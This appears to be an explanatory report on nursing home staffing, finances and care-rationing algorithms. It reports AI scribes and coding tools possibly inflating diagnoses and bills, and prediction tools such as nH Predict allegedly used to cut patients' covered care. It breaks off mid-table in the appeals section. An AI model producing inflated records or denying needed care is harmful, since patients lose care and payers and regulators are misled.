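The published mortality estimate comes from Medical Xpress' *Generous parental leave leads to staff shortages, nursing home deaths* (2021), a summary provided by the journal's publisher. Multiplied by a 10% loss of nurses, it implies that about 19% more residents died within a year. The working paper's 13% increase has a different denominator. It measures deaths in nursing homes as a share of everyone aged 85 and over, wherever they lived, which rose from about 7.8% to 8.8%. Among nursing home residents, the working paper found an increase of about 16%.

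Total deaths in the more exposed counties also rose, though by somewhat less, and hospital deaths among the very old did not fall, so the increase was not just a shift in where people died. The working paper estimated about 1,700 extra deaths a year among people aged 65 and over after a loss of 1,200 nurses. *Nursing Shortages Cause Real Harm to Patients. Policymakers Should Pay Attention* (Kellogg Insight, 2021) reports that for each day a home was short of a nurse, residents lost more than a day of life.

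The 13% estimate has a margin of error of roughly 6% to 20%, and Denmark had only 16 counties or equivalent areas to compare. A bigger worry is that homes lost nearly seven nurses for each one the exposure formula predicted would be on leave. Friedrich and Hackmann suggest that the formula undercounted leave-takers, that many never came back to the same job market, and that overworked colleagues quit. These explanations are sensible, but something else may also have been happening in counties with many young nurses. One piece of evidence against this is that mortality in those counties was not already rising before 1994.

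After 1996, deaths in nursing homes as a share of the elderly population returned to normal, partly because fewer old people lived in homes by then. Some had died and others had moved to different care. The death rate among those who stayed remained above normal for longer.

### Why hospitals coped better

Danish hospitals lost a larger share of their nurses without a detectable rise in mortality. Care did get worse, since more patients had to come back within a month. But doctors made the most dangerous decisions, and hardly any of them took the leave. Hospitals had about 3.3 nurses for every doctor, while nursing homes had 300. Hospitals could also postpone new equipment, send less urgent patients elsewhere and stagger their nurses' leave, while nursing homes have fewer such options.

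In the homes, the extra deaths came largely from heart, circulation and lung diseases that a hospital could have treated. After the nurses left, the sickest residents went to hospital less often, and the residents who did go were healthier than those sent before. Friedrich and Hackmann infer that hurried nurses missed the residents who were getting dangerously ill. Such illness can be easy to miss, because a resident with pneumonia may only seem a little sleepier than the day before.

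The average resident was 82 in both American and Danish homes in the 1990s, and both had very few doctors on site. But Danish homes had about 28% more nurses per resident and were less than half the size. An American home can raise wages to attract a replacement, if it can afford to, so it might lose fewer nurses under a similar policy. Each nurse it did lose might matter more, since it had fewer per resident to begin with.

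### Paying homes more

The economist Martin Hackmann, using data from Pennsylvania for 2000 to 2002, estimated that a 10% rise in the rates Medicaid pays nursing homes would increase skilled nurses per resident by 8.7%, or 7.2 minutes of care a day. *Meeting the needs of the elderly* (2019), an American Economic Association article, explains that a higher rate makes Medicaid residents worth competing for, and that homes compete by hiring nurses.

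In Hackmann's model, when nursing homes were paid more, about 45% of the extra money went to profit, and homes lowered their prices for private payers by 4.9%. Encouraging new homes to open also improved staffing, but paying existing homes more added over seven times as many nurses per dollar because each new building had large fixed costs.

These results come from simulations and concern staffing rather than health. The gain was 10 minutes in an earlier version instead of 7.2, according to The Journalist's Resource, so the conversion into minutes is somewhat uncertain. The mechanism also works only if families notice staffing and homes want more residents.

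Gandhi, Olenski and colleagues studied actual payment changes, and their results were less encouraging. A reform that tied payment to staffing substantially increased staffing, especially in homes with many Medicaid residents, and the homes mostly hired workers in lower-paid roles. A rate increase without that condition had no detectable effect on staffing. This finding and Hackmann's simulation may both be right for their own time and place, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that extra money reaches residents.

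### Raising the lowest wages

Higher minimum wages raise nursing homes' costs. Managers might respond by cutting staff, or the better pay might keep good aides from leaving. Ruffini used records from 1991 to 2017 to compare homes in neighbouring counties where the minimum wage rose in one county but not the other.

A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised aides' earnings by 1.2% to 2%, with no significant loss of jobs. Inspection violations fell by 1% to 2%, and the share of residents with moderate to severe pressure sores fell by 1.7%. Deaths in nursing homes fell by about 3%, equivalent to at least 15,000 a year nationwide. Profits did not change significantly, because homes charged private residents more and admitted more of them. According to McKnight's, the later journal article reports a price increase of about $5.90 a day for private residents and 0.3 fewer Medicaid residents per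 100 beds.

The effect on deaths is surprisingly large for a 2% raise, which is 26 cents an hour at the typical wage of about $13. Ruffini found that recorded changes in who lived in the homes could not explain most of the improvement, but the shift towards private payers may have brought in people who were healthier in ways the records missed. The study of buyouts had the same problem. The smaller improvements in sores and violations are easier to believe, and they also suggest that care improved.

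A British study by Giupponi and Machin, which Ruffini cites, found that a national minimum wage increase led to more inspection violations in care homes. British homes had little room to raise their prices, and care seems to have suffered, whereas residents did better where homes could pass the cost on. This comparison is perhaps the closest these studies come to a direct test of cost pressure, but the two countries differ in many other ways, so prices may not be the whole explanation.

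### When staff keep leaving

Ruffini attributes the better outcomes mainly to aides working harder and staying longer. Between 62% and 86% of American nursing assistants change employers each year. A new aide doesn't know that one resident stops talking when she has an infection, or that another refuses breakfast from strangers. MedPAC (2026) calls both nurse turnover and registered nurse staffing levels "concerning".

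Turnover is hard to study because badly run homes lose staff and also give bad care for other reasons. In *The Impact of Nurse Turnover on Quality of Care and Mortality*, Akosa Antwi and Bowblis (2016) used the Great Recession, when other jobs were scarce and workers had more reason to stay. Ruffini counts their work among several studies that found fewer deaths and violations when regulations or the wider economy improved staffing. Effects on other measures of health were mixed. Friedrich and Hackmann point out that studies based on recessions may overstate the benefit of extra staff, because more capable people take nursing home jobs when they can't find better ones.

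Homes can improve care without adding staff hours. Ruffini cites research finding that unionisation reduced staffing without making residents worse off, presumably because the remaining staff got more done. A home that used AI to help its staff get more done would also have a good case for needing fewer hours.

### What software could take over

None of these studies tested software, so any conclusions about AI drawn from them are inferences. The table roughly divides the work based on what each job involves. It assumes software and sensors without a robot body, though some Japanese homes use robots to help with lifting.

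| Task | What software could do | What still takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Draft notes, fill in forms, pass news to the next shift | Checking that the care happened |
| Night rounds | Detect movement, breathing or an empty bed | Changing sheets, turning her, giving her a drink |
| Alarms | Decide which call is most urgent | Going to the room |
| Spotting illness | Flag a change in pulse, weight or sleep | Examining her and getting treatment |
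| Washing and feeding | Remind staff and record what she ate | Nearly all of it |
| Company | Hold a conversation | Being someone she knows, who can take her hand |

Spotting illness looks like the best opportunity for AI. If many of the Danish residents died because nobody noticed them getting worse, a reliable warning could have saved some of them. But the data can't separate the effect of noticing from the effect of everything else nurses did, and a warning helps only if someone competent has time to act on it. Using software to replace nurses entirely, rather than just their observations, might repeat the Danish result.

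The effect on residents also depends on how the home uses the time it saves. Aides work 138 minutes (2.3 hours) per resident per day. Suppose records and rounds take 28 of those minutes, and a vendor promises to halve that.

| Situation | Paid aide time | Records and rounds | Time left for other care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 138 minutes | 28 | 110 |
| It works, and the home keeps its staff | 138 | 14 | 124 |
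| It works, and the home cuts 14 minutes | 124 | 14 | 110 |
| It saves only half as much, and the home still cuts 14 | 124 | 21 | 103 |

The 28 minutes and the savings are invented, but the differences are realistic in size. The 14 extra minutes of aides' time in the second row are about twice the nursing time that Hackmann's 10% rise in Medicaid rates would add. The seven minutes lost in the last row are about twice the cut in aides' time that followed private equity buyouts. Managers have to set the roster before they know how much time the software saves, so the loss in the last row could happen without anyone intending it.

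For a home, saving $10 on a resident's care is much like receiving $10 more for her. Hackmann's model suggests that residents would get some of the benefit through better staffing, but the payment increase that Gandhi, Olenski and colleagues studied suggests they might get none unless the payer attaches conditions. Homes with high turnover would have a selfish reason to share the savings, since aides with less paperwork and more time for residents might stay longer. If a home instead has fewer aides answer more alarms, the aides will probably leave sooner.

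Families and regulators can look up hours per resident day, but they could not tell from that figure which of these things had happened. It is the same in the first two rows, although residents get 14 more minutes of care in the second. It is also the same in the last two rows, although the seven-minute loss of care occurs only in the last.

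## How reported quality and profits compare with independent records

Nursing homes supply much of the evidence used to judge them. They report their own costs and profits, and their staff report residents' falls, pain and pressure sores. Researchers can check these reports against records the home doesn't control. Where no such records exist, they can look for sudden jumps in the reported figures that no change at the home explains. Gandhi and Olenski used the second approach to study profits.

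### Homes that look poor and sell for high prices

Closure rates and sale prices suggest that nursing homes are more profitable than their federal cost reports show. In *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, a 2024 working paper revised in September 2025, Gandhi and Olenski found an average reported profit margin of 0.13%, and 46.6% of homes reported a loss in 2019. But only about 1% of homes close each year, and buyers pay around $100,000 per bed for homes that report average earnings of $1,311 per bed. The federal reports are unaudited and contain some implausible entries, such as an annual profit of more than $6 billion for a 25-bed home.

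One possible explanation is tunnelling, in which a home overpays a related party. The owner's profit then appears as a cost in the home's accounts and as income in the accounts of a company that regulators watch less closely. Gandhi and Olenski studied this practice in Illinois, which has required homes to itemise payments to related parties since 2000. In 99% of cases, the home and the related party had exactly the same owners. These payments grew from 5.5% of homes' spending in 2000 to 12% in 2021, and more than three quarters of the money went on rent and management.

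Nobody can tell from a rent payment alone whether it is too high. Gandhi and Olenski therefore looked at homes that switched: 83 that had owned their building and began renting it from a related party, and 79 that began paying a related management company. They compared each home's costs in the four years before and after the switch with costs at homes that hadn't switched. The building and its ultimate owner are the same the day after a switch as the day before, so real costs should hardly change. If reported costs jump, most of the jump is probably markup. In symbols:

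true cost = direct costs + θ × payments to the related party

Here θ is the share of each payment that covers a real cost, and the rest is hidden profit. The estimates of θ were 0.64 for real estate and 0.58 for management, so about 36 cents of each dollar paid for real estate and 42 cents of each dollar paid for management were profit. The margins of error are wide, so the profit could be 16 to 56 cents for real estate and 12 to 72 cents for management.

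### One home renting from its owner

On average, homes that began renting from a related party no longer had $2,561 per bed in ownership costs, such as interest and depreciation, but started paying the related party $4,328 per bed. The table applies those averages to an invented home with 100 beds and a profit of $150,000. It assumes the landlord company takes over the same ownership costs.

| | Home owns its building | Home rents from its owner |
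|---|---|---|
| Income left after all other costs | $406,100 | $406,100 |
| Ownership costs or rent | $256,100 | $432,800 |
| Home's reported profit | $150,000 | −$26,700 |
| Landlord company's profit | None | $176,700 |
| Owner's total profit | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The owner is exactly as rich as before, but the home now reports a loss.

Across the homes that switched, total real estate costs rose by $1,744 per bed (42%) and management costs by $1,124 (25%). The whole increase in management costs was in the category that includes administrators' salaries, and owners often count as administrators. Spending on clerical staff didn't rise, though one would expect it to if the new company were doing more work.

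"Inflated" may be too strong a word for some of the rents. The homes had owned their buildings for 31 years on average, so their ownership costs on paper were low, and an unrelated landlord would probably also have charged more than those costs. Gandhi and Olenski calculate that the average rent would give a 6% return on a building worth about $75,600 per bed, which isn't unreasonable. But even a fair rent goes to the owner, so it should count when judging whether the owner could afford another night aide.

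### How much profit the accounts leave out

Applying these markups to all Illinois homes, Gandhi and Olenski estimate that 68% of profits in 2019 were hidden, compared with 57% in 2000. The average home reported a profit of $137,632, but its estimated profit, including the hidden part, was $428,398. (The first version of the study put the hidden share at 63%, the figure in UCLA Anderson Review's *Nursing Home Industry Profits Obscured by Related-Party Transactions*.) The hidden amounts varied widely. About a third of the yearly reports showed no payments to related parties. Among the rest, the top 5% hid at least $1.29 million.

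The 68% figure is less certain than the jump in costs. It comes from one state, and it assumes that the majority of homes, which already paid related parties when the data began, had the same markups as the homes that switched later.

Hidden profits would explain why investors pay so much. The study calculates the internal rate of return, the yearly return a buyer can expect on the purchase price. At a price of $100,000 per bed, reported profits alone give a return of 4.83%. Including hidden profits of about $2,770 per bed each year raises it to 10.46%.

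The remaining gain comes from the sale of the building. After the average sale to a related party, the home's assets fell by $32,827 per bed more than its debts did, which suggests that the related party bought the building cheaply. Gandhi and Olenski add $21,569 for the rise in property values since the original purchase, for a total of $54,396 per bed moved off the home's books. Including this gain brings the return to 13.11%. A market research firm, using a somewhat different measure, estimated typical nursing home returns at 12% to 12.5% between 2014 and 2019, so the adjusted figure is much more believable than 4.83%.

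### Why an owner may want the home to look poor

Some of the benefit comes through Medicaid. At least 31 states consider homes' reported costs when they set payment rates, so a higher rent can lead to a higher rate. Illinois tries to correct for this, but Gandhi and Olenski think such efforts usually fall short.

The industry can also cite low reported profits when it opposes regulation. When its trade association sued to overturn the federal staffing minimum, it cited a finding that nearly 60% of homes had negative operating margins. In Illinois, the hidden profits would have paid for enough registered nurses to raise average registered nurse staffing from 0.69 to 0.93 hours per resident day, and the share of homes meeting the rule's standard for registered nurses from 55% to 79%. Gandhi and Olenski use this only to illustrate the scale of the hidden profits. Some owners would leave the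 business if they lost those profits, and the extra nurses might be hard to find.

A home that owns almost nothing is a poor target for a lawsuit, because a family that wins may collect little. Gandhi and Olenski checked this with national data on 1,336 homes that began renting from a related party. Malpractice spending fell by 32%, or about $25,900 a year for a 125-bed home. The entire saving came from insurance premiums, while payments to people who had won claims hardly changed. The homes probably bought less cover because they had less to protect. Liability worked very well in the laboratory markets, where sellers couldn't escape it, but these owners have legally reduced what they stand to lose.

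Staffing, falls and hospital admissions stayed about the same when homes began paying related parties, though the estimates for falls and admissions are too imprecise to rule out a real effect. The study is good evidence about what owners could afford, but these results give little reason to think that tunnelling itself harms residents.

### Which records of care are hard to falsify

Therapy was the exception among the services that homes bought from related parties, with an estimated markup of 2%, indistinguishable from zero. Owners seem to have taken their profit through the services that were hardest to check. Medicare can check therapy against bills and residents' assessments, but there is no way to count units of management.

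Records of care differ in the same way.

| Record | Who produces it | What a false entry would take | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Medicare's own files | Hiding a death from the government | Whether better care would have prevented it |
| Hospital admissions | The hospital, in its bill | The hospital's help | Residents who needed a hospital and never went |
| Staff hours | The home, from payroll | Invented shifts that match the wages | What staff did with the time |
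| Falls, pain, pressure sores | The home's staff, on an assessment form | One wrong or missing entry | Anything nobody noticed |

The choice of record can change a study's conclusion. In Braun and colleagues' study of private equity buyouts, residents did worse on outcomes taken from insurance claims but not on those that homes report themselves. Homes may have failed to record some of the harm, or the buyouts may have affected only some outcomes. The study compared averages, so it can't show that any particular home failed to record harm.

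Staffing has become harder to misreport because nursing homes now submit daily hours from their payroll to a federal database. An owner who added a fictitious nurse would also need wage and tax records that matched the reported hours.

Even an accurate record can mislead. When Danish nursing homes lost nurses, their sickest residents went to hospital less often, so the homes would have looked better if judged on admissions alone. Deaths are harder to miss, but a record of a death comes too late to help that resident, and a small home has too few deaths to distinguish poor care from bad luck.

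### The Brookdale settlement

The federal star ratings combine inspection results with staffing and quality figures that homes supply, so a home can raise its rating by falsely reporting its staffing. Courthouse News' *Brookdale Senior Living Center settles California case over inflated ratings* reports that California accused Brookdale Senior Living, a national chain with ten facilities in the state, of inflating its ratings by overstating its nurses' hours to CMS. The state also alleged that Brookdale had moved residents out without proper notice.

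The case ended in March 2022 with the California Attorney General's *[Proposed] Final Judgment and Injunction*, which a judge signed with both sides' agreement. Brookdale had to pay $3.25 million: $2.4 million in penalties, $550,000 in costs, and $300,000 for a local programme that takes up residents' complaints. The judgment also bars Brookdale from giving CMS false or misleading information for the ratings.

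Brookdale settled without admitting wrongdoing. Its spokesperson said there were "no findings Brookdale violated any laws or engaged in wrongdoing," and that settling cost no more than continuing to fight the case. Since there was no trial, nobody established how far the reported hours differed from the real ones, and the case can't be used to estimate how common it is to overstate hours.

The judgment also gave an outside specialist, paid for by Brookdale, 18 months of access to the company's records, buildings and residents. This is about as thorough as a check on self-reported data can get, but the specialist had to keep the findings confidential and reported only to Brookdale and the prosecutors, so families choosing a home were little better informed.

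### AI-written records and higher bills

AI already writes records that affect payment in hospitals and clinics. An ambient scribe listens to a doctor and patient and drafts the note, and some products also suggest billing codes. American doctors bill office visits at up to five levels of complexity, and hospitals usually earn more for an admission with recorded complications. A fuller note can therefore raise the bill without a change in care. It can also correct a bill that would have been too low because a busy doctor left things out.

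Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Compared with the others, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Medicare uses these units to price doctors' work. Insurers didn't reject a larger share of adopters' claims.

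More intensive billing probably explains only a small part of this increase. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit. The study's totals imply roughly seven to ten visits per physician per week, so higher billing per visit would account for at most about 0.4 of the 1.81 units. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, which could account for most of the rest. Physicians chose whether to use the scribe, so adopters may have been planning to see more patients anyway.

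Figures from vendors are larger. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), cites a health system where established patients' visits at the two highest billing levels rose by 5% and 7% after it adopted a scribe. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure, but that number comes from a report on one vendor's product. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites vendor figures from Riverside Health in Virginia, where billed work rose by 11% and diagnoses that can raise insurers' payments rose by 14% per visit.

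Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. The study had no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and scribes spread widely only towards the end of the period, so the increase might have happened without AI. Trilliant Health thinks fuller notes are a more likely cause than fraud.

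Insurers have reported the most suspicious pattern. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth with blood transfusions, a common treatment for it. In hospitals where the diagnosis was growing fastest, it rose from 4.0% of maternity admissions in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system with especially fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

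Some of the growth may have been the fast-growing hospitals catching up, since other hospitals already recorded this anaemia in 7.9% of admissions at the start. Milder cases also don't need a transfusion. But catching up can't easily explain why the fast-growing hospitals overtook the rest, and the audit suggests many of their diagnoses were wrong. The role of AI is much less clear. Wennberg and colleagues inferred AI's role from the timing and from vendors' announcements, and did not measure which hospitals used it to code these cases.

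The cost estimates have the same weakness. The insurers' association, BCBSA, said that $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports a later estimate for the association of about $942 million over two years. Vendors reply that their tools correct years of incomplete records. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend to sicker patients, new coding rules and greater accuracy. It adds that insurers have inflated diagnoses themselves, citing a MedPAC finding that this contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. Both sides have money at stake, though each makes a fair criticism of the other.

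### When the software writes the evidence

Nursing homes have a similar incentive. Recording a new resident as frailer than she is can raise their payment, and it also makes her later decline look less like the home's fault. A manager can get such records without asking for false notes, by continuing to buy whichever AI product brings in the most revenue.

If one AI system drafts the night notes, the assessment that sets the payment and the form behind the public quality figures, an inspector who compares the three will find that they agree. But their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because a mistake in the notes can pass into the other two. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a comparison of two AI scribes with ordinary note-taking, in which both scribes reduced burnout on some measures but still made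 clinically significant errors.

AI can also leave better evidence than paper records did. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the signed note, which would catch a diagnosis in the note that nobody discussed during the visit. These audits would work less well at night in a care home, where an aide may turn a sleeping resident without speaking. The recording would then sound much the same whether or not the aide came.

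Payroll records provide a cruder test. In a home with 83 residents, checking each resident four times a night for five minutes at a time would take nearly 28 aide-hours. If the notes list every check but payroll shows only three aides on eight-hour shifts, the aides rushed or skipped some of them. Four aides would have enough time, but payroll couldn't show whether they made the checks.

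## What court and agency records show about algorithms that ration care

Companies seldom publish the rules their software uses to limit care. Outsiders mostly learn about them from lawsuits, where courts can make companies hand over emails, pay plans and time sheets, and from public agencies that use such software themselves. Three American cases have left useful records. The assisted living chain Brookdale used a formula to set staffing, UnitedHealth uses a model to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, and Medicare pays contractors to screen requests for certain procedures with AI. Each tool can err toward too much care or too little, but in all three cases someone makes or saves money when a person gets too little.

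### How Brookdale turned minutes into staff

Brookdale's formula, Service Alignment, began about two decades ago, when a chain called Alterra used stopwatches to time caregivers as they made beds and changed soiled briefs, according to The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024). Brookdale acquired the formula along with Alterra and extended it to all its homes between 2013 and 2016. The company was growing to nearly 1,200 homes at the time, but by 2024 it had 652.

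Staff assess each resident and list the tasks she needs. The program then adds up the standard times, roughly like this:

permitted staff time = sum, over all residents and tasks, of (times per shift × standard minutes)

Dividing the total by the length of a shift gives the number of employees a manager may schedule.

At a home near Fort Worth, the formula allowed 20 minutes for a shower, and residents often couldn't undress, wash and dress again in that time. Former managers told the Post that a shower can take two or three times as long with a resident who has dementia, because she may not recognise the caregiver and may refuse to undress. If a home has 20 such residents and each has two 50-minute showers a week, the formula is 30 minutes short on each of 40 showers. That adds up to 20 hours a week, or half of a full-time job.

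A standard time that is right on average for a whole chain can be too short for a dementia unit, where nearly all the slow showers happen. Staff have to take the missing 20 hours from something else. In 2016 a night worker in Florida told Brookdale's internal tip line that colleagues were cleaning residents with wet wipes instead of showering them, and were setting the thermostat to 64°F (18°C) because the cold kept residents in bed. This is one complaint from one home, but a visiting family would probably not notice staff saving time in these ways.

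The formula also accounted poorly for building layout. At one Florida site, it recommended fewer caregivers than there were buildings. A manager in Denver said he quit after three months because it treated his four buildings as one. In Chicago, staff needed many trips to bring residents to dinner because the elevators were small. Brookdale sent somebody to study the trips and then restored the old staffing level, so a complaint could succeed, at least when the time the formula had missed was easy to measure.

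When a resident's care took longer than the standard time, Brookdale usually reassessed her and, if necessary, charged her more. One Texas home charged an extra $703 a month for a resident who routinely wandered the hallways. At another home, residents with special cognitive or psychological needs paid an extra $468 to $703 a month, for which the formula allotted about 14 more minutes of care a day. That works out to $67 to $100 an hour for about seven hours a month. The fee also had to cover costs other than wages, so what remained after wages wasn't all profit. But Brookdale saved on staff if nobody reported that care was taking longer than the standard, and could raise the fee if somebody did.

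### Cuts in full, increases capped

When Brookdale began using the formula, many homes had to cut staff. Kelly Rubin, a senior director, wrote to regional managers that no home would get more than two additional full-time employees, even if the formula recommended more. If the formula's errors were random, it would assign too many staff to some homes and too few to others, and Brookdale's cap would limit the overstaffing more than the understaffing.

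A rule like this is a one-sided override, in which people follow the tool when it recommends less care and overrule it when it recommends more. Suppose a chain has ten homes with 30 employees each, and the formula recommends 25 employees for five homes and 35 for the other five. Following it everywhere would leave the average at 30. If increases are capped at two employees, five homes drop to 25 and five rise only to 32, so the average falls to 28.5, a 5% staff cut, even though the formula recommended no overall cut.

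Rubin's email explained the cap by saying that the old and new systems calculated differently, so switching between them did not in itself justify more labour. She later told the Post that she had expected increases because Brookdale generally staffed its homes more generously than the roughly 500 newly acquired ones, and that her message was meant to help managers judge the new figures. It is sensible to distrust a sudden recommendation from an unfamiliar system, whether it is to add five employees or to cut five, but the Post did not report any limit on cuts in the email.

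Former Brookdale employees said that managers who scheduled more staff than the formula advised had to propose a plan of correction, and that those who did so repeatedly risked losing part of their annual bonus. Brookdale called this description inaccurate but wouldn't elaborate. In 2020, Patricia McNeal, who ran a home in Jacksonville, Florida, scheduled additional workers as "training" staff without approval. Brookdale fired her and wrote in its documents that she had not shown good stewardship of the company's resources.

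Brookdale told Senior Housing News that the tool was guidance local leaders could depart from and that it "does not dictate staffing maximums." That is hard to reconcile with the cap of two, at least for the years when homes were switching over. Andrew Smith, then the chief executive, told financial analysts in 2013 that a main goal was "to make sure that we don't over-staff." Any business wants to avoid overstaffing, so his remark is weak evidence that he would accept too few staff. But the company had a strong motive to cut costs, having lost money in 18 of the 19 years before the Post's report.

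Service Alignment is arithmetic and involves no machine learning, but a learned system could reproduce the same faults and make them harder to detect. A model trained on Brookdale's old records would learn how long caregivers had spent on each shower. If they had been rushing for years, its estimate of the time a resident needs would be the rushed time. Managers could argue with the stopwatch figure because they knew it was 20 minutes. A prediction that combined hundreds of variables would be harder to argue with, and head office could cap it just as easily.

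### Time sheets, a death and a failed class action

Residents' lawyers tried to measure the shortage with Brookdale's time sheets. Their expert examined staffing between 2016 and 2022 at seven homes in North Carolina, which sets minimum staffing for assisted living. All seven fell below the minimum in at least 10% of shifts, and four did so in at least a third. An expert for Brookdale replied that the analysis left out employees who clocked in under other jobs, such as cook, but helped with care when they had time.

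The objection is fair, but the time sheets could also overstate care. Caregivers at some Brookdale homes also did laundry, cleaned rooms and served meals, and the time sheets don't separate those hours from hours of care. The gaps also don't show that the formula was to blame. Brookdale says the formula sets staffing above state minimums, which the plaintiffs dispute. If Brookdale is right, shifts may have fallen short because workers were ill or homes couldn't fill their vacancies.

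It is even harder to show that the formula caused an injury. A few weeks after McNeal lost her job, 89-year-old Louise Walker fell in her room at the same home and later died of a brain haemorrhage. The police found that staff had left her alone for two hours and 40 minutes, though the home's policy was to check at least every two hours, and state investigators cited the home for neglect. McNeal had been asking for more staff, so low staffing plausibly contributed. But the medication technician had also gone home early with permission that night, and the caregiver who found Walker took 40 minutes to call an ambulance service. Brookdale denied that it caused the death and pointed out that the family's own medical expert couldn't say a faster response would have saved her.

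Residents in California sued Brookdale over understaffing and other complaints, and some wanted to sue as a class, so that many people with the same grievance could share one case. In 2023 a federal judge refused to allow this for some of the claims, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that Brookdale's homes were "similarly staffed." The judge did not decide whether any home had too few staff. The ruling lends some support to Brookdale's claim that managers had discretion. It also shows how discretion can protect a company in court, because each family then has to prove that its own home was understaffed.

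That lawsuit, *Stiner v. Brookdale*, ended after eight years in a settlement that the court approved on October 24, 2025. RBGG, a law firm that represented the residents, lists the terms. Brookdale must make three of its roughly 40 California homes accessible to people with disabilities within five years. At two of the three, it must describe staffing more openly to residents and applicants, and report on staffing to the plaintiffs' lawyers for two years. RBGG's list includes no change to the staffing formula and no minimum number of staff.

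An investor had separately accused Brookdale's executives and directors of understaffing. Ruscoe (2025), in *Brookdale's $1.9M Deal Ends Investor Suit On Understaffing*, reports that this case ended in July 2025 with corporate reforms and $1.9 million in fees and expenses for the investor's lawyers. Because both cases settled, neither produced a verdict on Service Alignment. Brookdale's trade association, Argentum, had dismissed the Post's findings as isolated events and anecdotes, and the settlements did not resolve that dispute.

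### How nH Predict affects a nursing home stay

UnitedHealth's tool is used for patients who need rehabilitation in a nursing home between leaving hospital and going home. Many belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which Medicare pays a set amount for each member, so the insurer saves money on every day of nursing home care it does not cover. But a nursing home earns more if a profitable patient stays longer, as the evidence on private equity buyouts suggested, so an insurer also has a legitimate reason to check whether the patient needs to stay.

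UnitedHealth relies on a subsidiary, naviHealth, whose model compares each patient with similar past patients. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, says the model's database covers about six million people. The model estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy they will have and what help they will need afterwards. NaviHealth has also used the tool for other insurers, including Humana, which faces a lawsuit similar to UnitedHealth's.

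The fullest description of how staff use the prediction is the company's own, in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients in nursing homes. The prediction helps a coordinator arrange equipment or home care in time for the patient's discharge and choose when to review whether the stay is still medically necessary. At the review she can approve more days, but only a doctor can end coverage. If she is unsure, she refers the case to one of about 122 doctors. UnitedHealth maintains that the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the prediction.

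Even if all of this is accurate, the prediction can influence who loses coverage, because coverage can end at a review. Suppose the model predicts 17 days of care for a woman who will need 30. If the coordinator schedules her review for day 17 instead of day 28, the insurer gets an earlier chance to stop paying. The early review does her no harm if the doctor judges her case correctly, but if doctors sometimes make mistakes, earlier reviews lead to more of them.

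If the algorithm overestimates how long a patient needs care, the insurer may pay for a few unneeded days, which its staff have every reason to notice and correct. An underestimate costs the patient or her family, who must notice it themselves and appeal. Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old after whom the lawsuit is named, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter.

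### The alleged 1% target

The central accusation is that naviHealth did not let staff depart from the prediction. The *Complaint* (2023) that began the case and the *Amended Complaint* (2024) that replaced it allege that the company set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted days and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. The allegation draws on an investigation by the health news site STAT. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, documents that STAT obtained set the target at 3% in 2022 and narrowed it to 1% in 2023.

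STAT's *Denied by AI* describes 1% as an overall target, which would leave room for a few individual exceptions. Applied to each patient, it would be absurd, since 1% of a predicted 17-day stay is about four hours. Suppose a coordinator has 100 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days. The target allows her 17 extra days in total, which is 1% of their combined 1,700 days. If two patients each need ten days more than predicted, she exceeds the target unless others leave early. Each further exception has to be offset by shortening someone else's stay, whether or not that person is ready to go home.

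A target like this could work without anyone overriding the doctors. A coordinator who feared missing it could schedule reviews earlier and refer more cases, and the doctors could still decide each one honestly. How much the doctors use the prediction is also disputed. Ross and Herman, who reported STAT's investigation, obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited a prediction of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. The patient's coverage ended two days later. She belonged to a different insurer, Security Health Plan, and the director also said she had recovered enough, so the record shows that a doctor thought the prediction worth citing but doesn't prove that it decided her case.

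A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and that the company doesn't use them for coverage decisions. According to the same article, naviHealth's website advertised lower costs for health plans. A tool can save money by helping patients go home on time, so the advertisement doesn't contradict the spokesperson and is poor evidence of wrongful denials.

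### Appeals and the "90% error rate"

The 90% error rate often mentioned in reports about the case comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that those who did won about 90% of the time. Potter gives broader figures for 2023, when Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million approval requests of all kinds. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals.

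The table shows that such figures give little information about the refusals that nobody appealed. It counts every successful appeal as a corrected mistake, though some succeed because a doctor sends in a missing document.

| Figures | Appealed | Won on appeal | Share wrong if all other refusals were right | Share wrong if the others were like those appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, nH Predict | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | 90% |
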